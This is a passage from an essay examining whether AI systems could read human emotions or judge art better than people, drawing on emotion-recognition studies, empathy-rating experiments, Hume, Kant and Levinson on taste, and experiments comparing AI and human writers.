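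Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues observed part of this pattern in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024). They generated 1,280 questions about short stories. In one story, a student named Amy wants to go to a local state college and gets rejected, and the test-taker has to say how she feels. Other questions give Amy's emotion and ask which college she wanted or what happened. The researchers collected about 20 human answers to each question and counted the most common one as correct.

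On one set of questions about what had happened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the majority 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the average person. But when the question was whether a character had seen the outcome as safe, Claude agreed with the majority 61% of the time, compared with 70% for people.

Gandhi and colleagues also used appraisal theory, the source of the key for the question about Alfonso, to derive an answer to each question. On one set of emotion questions, the theory's answer matched the majority's only 41% of the time, while individual people matched it 69% of the time. Scored against the majority's answers, a test-taker who followed the theory perfectly would therefore have looked worse at reading emotion than the average person. The gap may be partly due to the simple version of the theory that the researchers used, which allowed only four emotions in each set. Still,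 the same answers can make a model superhuman on one key and below average on another.

A good reader of emotions should have the biggest advantage over most people when someone hides their feelings. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 questions about hidden emotions. In one, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. He says he was just freeing up memory on his phone. She replies that the two of them seem to be chatting happily and asks whether she should keep out of the way. Her words are polite, but she is dissatisfied and angry, according to the answer key.

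All nine models did worse on questions about hidden emotions than on ones about openly expressed emotions. In English, GPT-5's score fell from 60% to 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the hidden ones, at 38%. In Chinese, GPT-5's score fell only from 67% to 58%. The models often mistook quiet resistance for hurt. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt aggrieved, but the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction.

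These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. The models had to choose from 62 emotions, and a third of the questions had more than one correct label. Lv and colleagues compared the models' answers with experts' labels, not with other people's answers, so the scores don't show whether a typical person would do better. The nine models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may well score higher. A better model would not solve the other problem, which is that the junior colleague might plausibly feel both aggrieved and dissatisfied, and nobody can ask him because he is fictional.

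### What the person says they felt

Researchers can check a reading of a real person's emotions by asking that person. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the usual method in the 1990s. Researchers film two people having a conversation. One of them then watches the recording and reports their own thoughts and feelings at particular moments, and the other tries to infer them. Psychologists have traditionally called this skill "empathic accuracy". *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* uses "inferential accuracy" instead, because the older name wrongly implies that the skill always leads to kindness, when it can also help a poker player win an opponent's money.

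*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same criterion to social media. The researchers asked 123 people in the United States for posts they had written in the past year, and the writers marked each post as "neutral" or with the emotions it expressed, from a list of 27. Six strangers then labelled each of the 729 posts, three who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Five AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same posts. The researchers combined the labels within each group by majority vote.

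They scored each group on precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the emotions a group named that the author had also chosen. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the group found. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high. The figures below are averages across the emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
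|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers from a different demographic group | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Strangers from the same demographic group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| AI models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than both groups of people, but neither the models nor the people did well. One post said "Introducing Toki!" and explained that Toki was a ringneck dove. Its author had felt love, excitement and optimism, but the post gave readers very little evidence of these emotions. Strangers from an author's own demographic group matched or beat the models at recognising grief, sadness and curiosity.

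The models beat the same-group strangers only on recall. They found more of the emotions the author had felt, but the emotions they named were correct no more often. The voting may have exaggerated this advantage, because an emotion counted only if most of the group chose it, and the models generally agreed with each other more than the people did. On a different calculation that scored people individually, same-group strangers had an average recall of 0.39, so some of their correct guesses had probably been outvoted.

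In a second study, *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people said how they felt, removed the emotion word and asked 14 models to fill the gap. The writer's own word counted as the correct answer. For example, they removed "afraid" from a post by somebody who had won a film role and feared that the director would find out they couldn't act.

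The best result came from GPT-4o, which supplied the author's exact word 36% of the time after seeing four similar examples. A looser measure, which counted "furious" as a match for "angry", raised this only to 44%. In a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o was right about 35% of the time whether it saw an extract of about 350 words or the full post of about 1,350.

Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the post's author clearly disagreed, and asked three experts on emotion which word fitted better, without telling them which word was the model's. A majority preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89, and found the two equally good for 5. There was no majority for the other 22. GPT-4o was wrong about all 213 posts if the author's word is the correct answer, but it did slightly better than the authors if the experts decide.

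That result needs some caution, because the experts were unanimous on only 36% of the posts. When they chose the author's word, it was most often because it fitted the details of the situation. They were more likely to choose the model's word because it matched the textbook definition of an emotion. The model seems to have been good at naming the emotion that a given kind of situation should produce, which is also what it takes to answer the question about Alfonso correctly.

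### Excitement that listeners cannot hear

Speech carries information that text does not, such as tone and speed. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models on ten hours of recorded monologues. Straight after talking, the speakers had rated their own feelings for activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive).

The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient. An ordinary correlation is 1 whenever two sets of ratings rise and fall together in exact proportion, even if one set is always higher. The concordance correlation is 1 only if the ratings are equal:

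CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) / (variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

Suppose a speaker rates her excitement in three recordings as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the concordance correlation is 0.57 because each of the model's ratings is 0.2 too high. A concordance correlation of 0 means no agreement, and a negative value means that one set of ratings tends to fall when the other rises.

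One model learned to judge emotion in audio from podcast recordings that listeners had rated. On the monologues, its activation ratings had an agreement score of 0.48 with human observers' ratings but only about 0.03 with the speakers' own, which is almost no agreement.

The human observers did no better than the model. Their activation ratings had a slightly negative concordance with the speakers' own. The model had learned to predict listeners' ratings, which in these recordings were almost unrelated to how excited the speakers said they were. If it had been tested only on agreement with observers, it would have seemed fairly good at reading activation.

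Valence was easier for both observers and models. The observers' average ratings agreed with the speakers' at 0.35, and the best text models, working from transcripts, reached about the same figure. One text model reached 0.8 on the monologues it had judged most personally significant to the speakers, while the models' scores were close to zero on those it had judged least significant. This shows that a machine can read valence well under favourable conditions, but not that it does so better than people, because El-Tawil and colleagues give no matching figure for human observers on the most significant monologues.

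### Whether self-report is reliable

All these comparisons treat the person's own report as correct. Li and colleagues kept some labels that looked wrong because nobody else can check what a writer felt. Many writers also marked a post "neutral" although it contained clear signs of emotion. They may have felt nothing while writing it, forgotten what they felt, or hurried through the survey, which paid $2.50.

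Reports also depend on when people make them. El-Tawil and colleagues used a second set of recordings, in which actors rated their own emotions after watching themselves on video. Observers agreed with these ratings much more closely, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. Acting probably makes emotions easier to see, but the researchers think the delay also explains part of the difference. An actor watching the video has the same evidence as any other viewer, so the closer agreement might mean that the actors were judging the recording rather than remembering the feeling.

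Word choice adds more noise. Models often wrote "grateful" where the Reddit poster had written "thankful", which probably reveals little about who understands gratitude. People also differ in how many emotion words they use. If someone calls every bad feeling "stress", it is easy to match their word without understanding what they feel.

A simple check would be to ask the authors to label their posts again a month later. If they matched their own earlier labels 80% of the time, a reader who scored 75% would be close to the best anyone could do, and a difference between 79% and 81% would mean very little. Without this check, we don't know how much the models' F1 of 0.40 could improve. The authors might be very consistent, in which case readers are missing a lot, or so inconsistent that 0.40 is already respectable.

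Physical measurements would not settle the matter either. A heart monitor gives some evidence of how excited a speaker is. If its reading conflicted with both the speaker's own report and the observers' judgments, someone would still have to decide which of the three to accept as the measure of the feeling.

In some cases, though, it is reasonable to say that another person knew better. Suppose a man says he isn't angry with his sister, but a friend thinks he is. Over the next week he ignores her calls and cancels a visit, then admits he was furious all along. His admission is evidence that the friend was right. A machine could pass the same test if it predicted such admissions better than people's first reports did. This is the most direct way to test the popular idea that an AI might know how people feel better than they do themselves. It works only for feelings that people eventually recognise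 or act on. If the man never admits to anger and never behaves angrily, there is no good reason to prefer the machine's reading to his own.

### Sounding empathetic

A different kind of experiment, in which people rate written replies, is the source of many claims that AI is better with emotions than people are. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four of these experiments with 556 people. Participants read descriptions of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a human, then rated how compassionate each reply was and chose the better one.

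On average, raters judged GPT-4's replies more compassionate than the human replies and preferred them in all four experiments. In the first two, the human replies came from the better half of a group of ten online participants. In the last two, they came from five trained volunteers at a crisis line in Toronto. These volunteers normally help people by telephone, so a written exercise may not have shown them at their best.

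Knowing the source has had different effects in different experiments. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than human ones even when labels identified them as AI. They also describe an earlier experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. With accurate labels, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard. The label may have mattered more in that experiment because people were receiving the replies themselves, whereas Ovsyannikova's participants were judging replies to somebody else.

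Raters' preference for AI replies over human ones is well established. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared how three models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts seeking support. On average, raters gave the human replies 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. The paper also cites a combined analysis of 19 results that found an AI advantage of 0.54 standard deviations, which would put the average AI reply above about 70% of human ones.

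The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies that measured empathy. Seven found the AI at least as empathetic as physicians, and the other found no significant difference. In one of the eight, by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions as empathetic, compared with 5% of physicians' answers.

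A reply can show more or less understanding than its writer has. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people to comfort an AI that was playing someone in trouble. The participants said they felt empathy but regularly failed to put it into words, and they improved after an AI coach gave them personal feedback. Low ratings for human replies may therefore reflect poor writing more than poor reading of emotions. They may also reflect a lack of time. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers were much longer than the physicians', and a busy doctor may leave out sympathy to get to the diagnosis.

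Machines can also be good at one of these skills but not the other. Lv and colleagues had their nine models reply to people in distress as well as identify emotions. GPT-5 was one of the best at identifying emotions in English but came eighth in conversation, where it tended to offer several solutions to choose from. Kimi K2 was much worse at identifying emotions but came first in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models, judged which replies were better. The researchers chose it after comparing several AI judges with professional counsellors, but its rankings are still weaker evidence than ratings by the people who needed comforting.

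Psychologists also distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's feelings, from affective empathy, which is sharing them. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) found that large models scored higher than people, including psychology students, on standard tests of cognitive empathy and lower on tests of affective empathy. The result on cognitive empathy is about reading emotion, whereas affective empathy depends on whether AI has emotions at all, which a written test can't easily establish.

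### Choosing the right rivals

These experiments usually compare machines with strangers, but most people who are upset turn to someone who knows them. A sister who had heard about the dove for weeks might have known at once that its owner was excited. To claim that a machine reads emotions better than people do, researchers would have to compare it with friends and relatives as well as strangers and therapists, and score them all against real people's reports of their own feelings. They could do this with Ickes's method, by having the machine and the human participants watch the same recorded conversation and infer what the speaker was feeling at each moment.

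The researchers would then have to decide how much information about the speaker to give the machine. A friend has years of information that isn't in the recording. But if the machine can also read ten years of the speaker's messages, it may have more information than the friend, and could win for that reason alone, without being any better at interpreting it. This would still count if superintelligence is defined by performance, but it wouldn't show that the machine could read a stranger's emotions.

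An experiment like this could show that a machine matches people's own reports more often than their friends do, or more often than a group of experienced therapists. It could not easily show that the machine beats everyone, because there is no known human champion to compare it with. If the speakers' reports are inconsistent or the recordings leave out information a reader would need, it also could not show an advantage as large as the one chess programs have over grandmasters. Guessing activation perfectly in the monologues would have required a cue in the speakers' voices that neither the observers nor the models could detect, and that cue may not have existed.

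## Whether one judge can have better taste than another

People can usually correct someone who misreads their emotions, but a judgment of how good a poem is can't be checked this way. If two critics disagree about a poem, either there is no fact about which of them is right, or something other than their opinions determines it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about which of these is true, and the answer determines whether a machine could have better taste than people or only different taste.

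The philosopher C. J. Ducasse argues in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed* that "good taste" means either the speaker's own taste, the taste of people the speaker likes, or the taste of people the speaker would like to please. He thinks we can't test taste the way we can test whether a tool suits a task, and that neither wide agreement nor long approval can prove that something is beautiful. If he is right, anyone who says that a machine has superhuman taste is only expressing admiration for it.

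### Hume and the taste of leather

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts close to this position. On this view, a belief can be false because it refers to something outside the mind, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can feel differently about the same object without any of them being mistaken. Beauty belongs to the feeling, not the object. But Hume also observes that in practice nobody treats all tastes as equal. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

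Hume reconciles the two points by arguing that objects have qualities that naturally produce these feelings, and that some people are much better at noticing those qualities. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

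Finding the key in the wine is an outside check, like the result of a chess game. It proves that the kinsmen could detect something everyone else had missed, but not that the wine was otherwise good, or even that a hint of leather makes wine worse. A laboratory instrument might have found the leather and the iron without giving anyone a reason to drink the wine or pour it away. Likewise, a machine could detect far more in a novel than any reader, but that alone would not make it a better judge of novels.

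A poem contains no physical proof of which critic is right, so Hume relies on a general rule of art, supported by examples that both sides accept. If a critic enjoys an effect when it is obvious but sees nothing in a poem that uses it faintly, someone can show him that the effect is the same, and he then has to admit that he missed it. The rules come from experience of what has pleased people in many countries and periods. If readers enjoy something that breaks the rules, Hume says, it is not a fault. His external check on taste therefore still depends on human pleasure.

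Hume gives five marks of a true judge:

- **Delicacy:** the judge notices and responds to fine details.
- **Practice:** long experience of an art turns a confused first impression into a distinct one. Hume also advises going through an important work more than once.
- **Comparison:** someone who has seen few paintings may admire a crude one for its bright colours.
- **Freedom from prejudice:** the judge ignores friendship or rivalry with the author, and tries to see a speech or poem as its intended audience would.
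- **Good sense:** the judge can follow how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose.

Few people have all five marks, and the standard of taste is the joint verdict of those who do. This can look circular, because we seem to need to know which works are good before we can identify the good critics. Hume replies that whether a particular person has the marks is a question of fact. For some marks, we can settle that question before anyone agrees on which plays are good, for example by finding out how many plays a critic has seen or whether she is married to the playwright. Delicacy is harder to establish this way, because Hume's best test for it is the person's response to works already known to be excellent.

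True judges may still disagree. Hume suggests that a reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and says we choose authors as we choose friends, because they resemble us. He thinks no standard can settle such disagreements. Even a perfect judge could not say whether Ovid or Tacitus should be everyone's favourite, though it might know which one a particular reader would prefer.

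*The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that large language models may fit Hume's description better than any person does, because they have read far more than anyone could in a lifetime and have no friends or rivals among the authors. The argument is convincing on practice and comparison but weaker on freedom from prejudice, since a model that learns from centuries of criticism can also learn the critics' prejudices. The essay also concedes that the models feel nothing, and calls them a mirror of human judgment. This weakens its case considerably, because the delicacy Hume asks for is partly a delicacy of feeling.

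### Kant and the judge that feels nothing

Immanuel Kant, in *Analytic of the Beautiful*, the opening part of his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), holds that people decide whether something is beautiful by their own pleasure or displeasure. On this view, a judge without feelings could not judge beauty at all. Kant does not count "This rose is beautiful" as knowledge about the rose, because unlike "This rose is red", it rests on what the speaker feels when looking at the rose.

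Kant thinks that someone who calls a rose beautiful demands that everyone agree, whereas someone who says she likes a certain wine makes no claim on anybody else. He denies that the demand can be supported by collecting votes or asking other people what they feel, or by a proof, because no proof could force anyone to agree. For the same reason, he says there can be no science of the beautiful, since a science would have to prove whether a thing was beautiful.

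A machine that felt nothing could read every review of a sonnet and correctly predict that people would call it beautiful. In Kant's terms, this would be a count of votes, not a judgment of taste. A person who praised the sonnet without having read it would not be making a judgment of taste either. On this view, the machine would not have better taste than a teenager who was moved by the poem, because it would have no taste at all.

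If the machine did have feelings, it could make judgments of taste, but other people couldn't simply adopt them. They would still have to read the sonnet and see what they felt. Kant's demand for agreement also relies on mental powers that he thinks all humans share, a point *Kantian Ontological Æsthetics* (Servaña, 2026) emphasises when applying Kant to art made with AI. A machine with very different powers might take pleasure in things that no human could enjoy, and it would then have no basis for demanding that humans agree.

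Philosophers disagree about whether taste begins with feeling. In *Aesthetic Taste*, Martínez Marín and Schellekens list five tasks that philosophers have given to taste: noticing qualities such as gracefulness, responding with pleasure or displeasure, judging value, applying words like "garish", and recognising and enjoying merit. A machine without feelings could do much of this if noticing comes first, but not if feeling comes first, because the other tasks would then amount to reporting feelings it doesn't have. Martínez Marín and Schellekens think neither account is enough, and argue that perception and emotion work together as people adjust their sensitivity to what they are looking at.

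In Proust, the novelist Bergotte reads a review of Vermeer's *View of Delft*, goes to see the painting, and notices a little patch of yellow wall for the first time. He finds it so beautiful that he decides he should have written his own books differently, then collapses and dies. The review directed his attention to the patch, but he felt its beauty himself. A machine that felt nothing could have written such a review. Hume also thought that many people who see little beauty for themselves can enjoy a fine passage once somebody points it out. So even if taste requires feeling, a machine that has none could be the best guide to art people have ever had, though its success would depend on what they felt when they looked.

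### Why anyone should follow a better judge

Even if some judges are better than others, it isn't obvious why other people should follow their preferences. A man who enjoys detective stories may learn that the best critics all prefer Henry James, but if he followed them he would be giving up books he enjoys for books that they enjoy. Jerrold Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's theory in a 2002 paper.

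Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, sets out Levinson's solution. Levinson starts from masterpieces, the works that have stood the test of time, and defines ideal critics as people who can fully appreciate them. The value of any work is its capacity to give such critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Their enjoyment is therefore evidence of which works offer the best experiences, so the man who likes detective stories has a reason to train his taste until he can enjoy those works too. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* follows Levinson in treating a standard as a way to predict which works will give us the most pleasure.

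This is a good answer if the critics' minds are enough like the reader's. Their enjoyment of Henry James is then evidence that the reader could learn to enjoy him too. But people differ even in their basic sensations, as Baltzly points out in *The Interpersonal Variability of Gustatory Sensation*. "Supertasters" have more taste buds than most people and find some foods bitter that others don't. A supertaster may be right that a cabbage contains something bitter and still be a bad guide to whether her guests will like it. A machine that perceived much more than people do, and based its likings on what it perceived, could be a bad guide for the same reason.

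A machine that enjoyed nothing could still support its recommendations with a record of its predictions. If it had told a reader which books he would, a year later, be glad to have read, and had been right nine times out of ten, he would have a good reason to try its next suggestion, even if he didn't believe it had any taste of its own.

It might be harder to predict what he would enjoy after years of training his taste. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a work, because their response depends on their character and life history, and refining their taste changes their character. A machine might estimate this better than he could, but it would have to predict how he would change, and he might reasonably not want to become that person.

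Levinson himself worried that perfect taste would make people too alike, because ideal critics who all preferred the same works would lose what he calls their "aesthetic personality". He replied that they would still have different histories, could choose differently among works of equal value, and would experience the same works in different ways. Riggle objects that Levinson defined an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so differences in history or experience don't count. Choices among equally good works count only if they are part of someone's personality, which Levinson has not shown. Riggle also doubts that there is any *aesthetic* reason to be unique. The worry is fairly remote with human critics, who are scattered and often disagree, but it would become more practical if hundreds of millions of people took advice from the same machine.

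### Taste and social class

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu raised a different doubt in *Distinction* (1979). His surveys in France found that people's favourite music varied with their class and education. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* was a favourite among university teachers, and *The Blue Danube* was more popular with manual workers. Bourdieu argued that such tastes help to maintain social differences as well as reflect them, because people use taste to recognise members of their own class and to keep others at a distance.

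If this is right, Hume's true judges may be people with the right upbringing, and their agreement may come from similar schooling. In *Does "Great" Art Exist?*, Zahrádka (2014) considers several objections to the idea of a canon of great works. He finds the sociological one the most serious, because it casts doubt on whether any aesthetic judgment could apply to everyone.

The origin of a judgment does not show that it is wrong. People from rich families are more likely to learn advanced mathematics, and their theorems are still true. But anyone can check a proof, whereas the people who check experts' judgments of taste are mostly other experts with a similar education. A machine trained to agree with them could learn their class preferences along with any real insight they had, and a high score for agreement would not show how much of each it had learned.

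A machine could also be learning a standard of taste that changes as soon as others learn it. If educated people like difficult music partly because few others do, they would like it less once a machine had taught everyone to enjoy it. They might then move on to something else, and the machine's standard would be out of date.

### When human responses decide what is good

For both Hume and Levinson, the quality of a work depends on the responses of suitable people. McGorrigan (2015), in *Objective Aesthetic Values in Art*, gives a precise statement of this kind of view, on which a work has a certain aesthetic value if and only if a human critic, in ideal circumstances for experiencing it, would experience it as having that value.

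The definition refers to what a critic *would* experience, so every living critic could be wrong. Suppose a machine ranks a forgotten novel above all the novels that critics admire, and the critics read it in a hurry and dislike it. If they would have loved it after two careful readings, the machine was right. In this sense a machine could have better taste than any actual person. But it would be right only because of how people would respond, so the most it could do is predict their responses perfectly. If ideal human critics would still dislike the novel, the machine is mistaken, however clever its reasons. A reader of emotions faces a similar limit, since it can do no better than match a person's own report.

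The ceiling also assumes that people's responses agree. Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, discusses "aesthetic alignment", the problem of fitting AI systems to human aesthetic preferences. Engineers usually train a system against a "ground truth", the answers they treat as correct. Google's Neural Image Assessment, for example, learned to predict the appeal of photographs from over 255,000 images rated by amateur photographers. Arielli argues that taste has no single ground truth. One viewer may find a photograph of a sunset beautiful while another finds it kitsch, and the same person may love ornament when young and prefer plain design later. An accurate system would have to predict how a particular person would respond at a particular time.

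Averaging the ratings may also lead a system to produce work that people like at first but soon find dull. Most people prefer a sunset to a dustbin, so a system that aims at the average will produce many sunsets. Arielli calls the result "artificial kitsch". A system can instead learn each person's preferences separately, but it may then show people only what they already like. Their tastes would stay different without developing, which is roughly the opposite of Levinson's worry.

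Arielli also considers machines that go beyond human taste. They might compose music so complex that only a small trained audience could enjoy it, as happened with Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone works, or that nobody could enjoy. People might then get a simplified version, much as chess programs can be set to play weakly enough for a human opponent.

A beginner who can't understand a chess program's move still has an excellent reason to trust it, because the program wins. A listener who hears only noise has no such reason to believe that the full version of the music is better than the simplified one. The machine could point out patterns in it, as the review did for Bergotte, and the listener might come to enjoy them. It could also have a good record of recommending pieces that he disliked at first and later loved. These are good reasons to listen again, but they depend on human responses.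 If no human could ever enjoy the music, even after training, it is hard to see what reason anyone would have to call the machine's taste better instead of just different.

### Four abilities called taste

Much of the confusion about superhuman taste comes from using one word for four abilities.

| Ability | Criterion for doing it better | Could a machine surpass every person? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people like | What they choose, or say they like, later | Yes |
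| Agreeing with experts | The experts' joint verdict | Yes |
| Having likings of one's own | None, unless some further standard ranks likings | Unclear what this would mean |
| Founding a standard that others come to accept | Whether people accept it, and why | Possibly |

The first two abilities need no feelings. A machine could also agree with experts more often than any one expert does, just as it could outscore every individual on an emotion test marked by majority opinion. But if the experts changed their minds after a discussion, the verdict would change too, and the machine would have to revise its predictions to match. It would be the best predictor of the experts' judgments but would have no authority over them.

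The third ability is having definite likings that one would keep even if nobody agreed, which is what people usually mean when they say that a friend has taste. Whether a machine's likings could be its own in this way is a question about preference. Nor can one person straightforwardly be better than another at having likings. A machine with stronger or more unusual likings than anyone else would not therefore have better ones.

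Great critics and artists have the fourth ability. They admire or make something that their contemporaries dismiss, and other people's taste gradually moves towards theirs. This would be the most impressive kind of superhuman taste, and a machine could not achieve it just by predicting what experts think now. It is also the hardest to recognise, because at first people cannot tell a judge who is ahead of them from one who is wrong.

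### Whether time vindicates good judges

One reply is that we can learn over time whose taste is better. Hume points out that Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Envy, fashion and the author's friends can make or ruin a reputation for a while, but their influence fades. If a machine admires works that critics reject, later generations may show that it was right by admiring them too.

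In his 1757 essay, Hume treats it as just as absurd to think John Bunyan as good as the essayist Joseph Addison as to think Ogilby as good as Milton. According to Robson's *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, most modern critics think Bunyan is better than Addison. A machine that preferred Bunyan in 1757 would have seemed to have terrible taste, but would now seem ahead of its time.

Robson gives a good defence of the test of time. A single judgment is easily distorted. One study found that right-handed people tended to prefer paintings with the main interest on the right, and left-handed people the reverse. In a major international music competition, the randomly assigned order in which musicians played affected their results. Critics in different centuries meet a work in very different circumstances, so such accidents are unlikely to explain why they all admire it.

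This works only if the critics judge independently. Suppose that five critics from different centuries compare two poems, that either poem is equally likely to be the better one, and that each critic picks the better one 70% of the time. If all five independently pick the same poem, the chance that they are right is

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.99

If the last four copy the first, the chance is still only 70%. Robson grants that critics influence each other, but notes that later critics often overturn earlier verdicts, which they would not do if they were merely copying. Critics' judgments could become less independent if critics everywhere consulted the same machine. The calculation also assumes that one of the poems is better, so it can't persuade someone like Ducasse, who denies this.

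Passing the test is evidence that a work is good, but failing it shows nothing about the work's quality. Robson notes that many works are lost, and that critics have undervalued others because of the artist's sex, race or class. So rejection is not a sign of quality either. If a hundred rejected novels include three that later generations admire, a judge who praised all hundred can claim to have discovered three neglected masterpieces, but was wrong about the other 97. To assess a machine's taste, we would need a list, made in advance, of everything it praised, not just its successes.

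A powerful judge might also cause the change in taste that seems to vindicate it. The psychologist James Cutting found that his students liked Impressionist paintings more after he had shown them the paintings repeatedly, even though they often hadn't noticed the repetition. A machine that chose what millions of people saw might make its favourites popular the same way. But repetition may not be enough, since Aaron Meskin and colleagues found in 2013 that people liked Thomas Kinkade's sentimental landscapes less after seeing them more often. Robson takes this as a sign that exposure favours good paintings, but a comparison between a few painters is weak support for such a broad conclusion. If a machine's favourites became popular only among people to whom it had recommended them, that would be evidence that it had influenced those people, not that it had judged well.

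The test is also slow. Robson considers only reputations that have lasted well over a century, and no language model's verdict is nearly that old. A quicker method would be to train a model only on texts written before 1900, ask it which books of that time people would admire a hundred years later, and compare its answers with those of the period's critics. Even if the model predicted later taste better than the critics did, its success would still be measured by what human readers came to admire.

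## Tests of AI taste in writing and in research

In early 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, wrote on X that "Taste is a new core skill". According to *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?*, a New York Times article syndicated in The Star, many people in the technology industry were wondering what work AI would leave for them, and one answer was that they would do the choosing. The developer Shawn Wang argued that when any idea is easy to carry out, people are tempted to carry out every idea, although most are not worth it. He calls the result "slop" and thinks the remedy is a person who guides the machine and selects from its output.

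Others in the debate meant something different by taste. Emily Segal, a brand consultant, said it depends on personal idiosyncrasy, so nobody can copy it. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, said taste in product design means anticipating what people want, and accepted that AI might learn to do this. The investor Will Manidis disliked the whole idea because it leaves people evaluating things at the end of the process instead of creating them.

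Sales figures can test the kind of prediction Spiegel describes, but no test can rank the personal likings Segal describes. Experiments can also test the ability Wang describes, which is to choose the better of two texts or research ideas. But experimenters first need a criterion for "better", and they have used very different ones.

### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared three AI models with 28 writers, all but one of whom had a master's degree in creative writing or were studying for one. Both groups wrote passages of 200 to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. Writers and models received the same instructions: twenty extracts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage to write afresh. The writers chose which authors to imitate, earned $75 a passage and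 had no deadline.

Judges then compared a human passage with an AI passage that had the same content, without knowing which was which. The judges were the writers, who never judged their own work, and 131 college-educated members of the public. A majority vote of three writers or five members of the public decided each comparison.

In a second round, Chakrabarty and Dhillon made a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on that author's complete works.

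| AI system | Pairs | Writers preferred the AI text | Public preferred the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models with instructions only | 150 | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4o trained on the author's books | 90 | 62% | 69% |

With instructions only, the writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs. The public chose the AI text in 56%, which is close enough to half that it could be chance, so the public clearly preferred AI only after the extra training. The writers' preferences changed much more, though part of that change may come from other differences between the rounds, since the second used one model instead of three and left out 20 of the authors. But the training clearly improved the imitation. When the writers judged which passage was closer to the author's own style, they chose the AI text in 81% of pairs after training, compared with 28% before.

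The two groups of judges seem to have valued different things. Members of the public often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' motives. Two separately objected to the same over-explaining in an imitation of Annie Ernaux.

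The writers also agreed with each other much more than the public did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers' judgments of quality scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and the public's between 0.07 and 0.22. Hume would have trusted the writers, who had more practice and had read more. Their vote is better evidence that the trained model's passages were good, because the result of a vote among people who hardly agree depends mostly on who was asked.

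Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the writers which texts they had preferred. One worried about having looked mainly for readability. Several decided that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the result. It is reasonable to value these, but doing so changes the criterion. If a passage is good only when a person has worked on it, a machine's writing fails however well it reads.

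The experiment shows that a specially trained AI could beat early-career writers at short imitations. It does not show that the AI could beat the authors it imitated, because Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original passages out of the quality contest in case judges recognised them. The experiment is also limited evidence about taste, because people had already chosen the authors, the books and the events of each passage, and the model chose only the words.

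### Writing well without judging well

A model can write a passage that readers prefer without being able to tell that it is the better one. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests judgment separately, with 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, ranging from poems to advertising copy. The researchers first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignored instructions. Trained annotators rated the rest for creativity on a four-point scale. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, so the test measures a model's agreement with a small panel.

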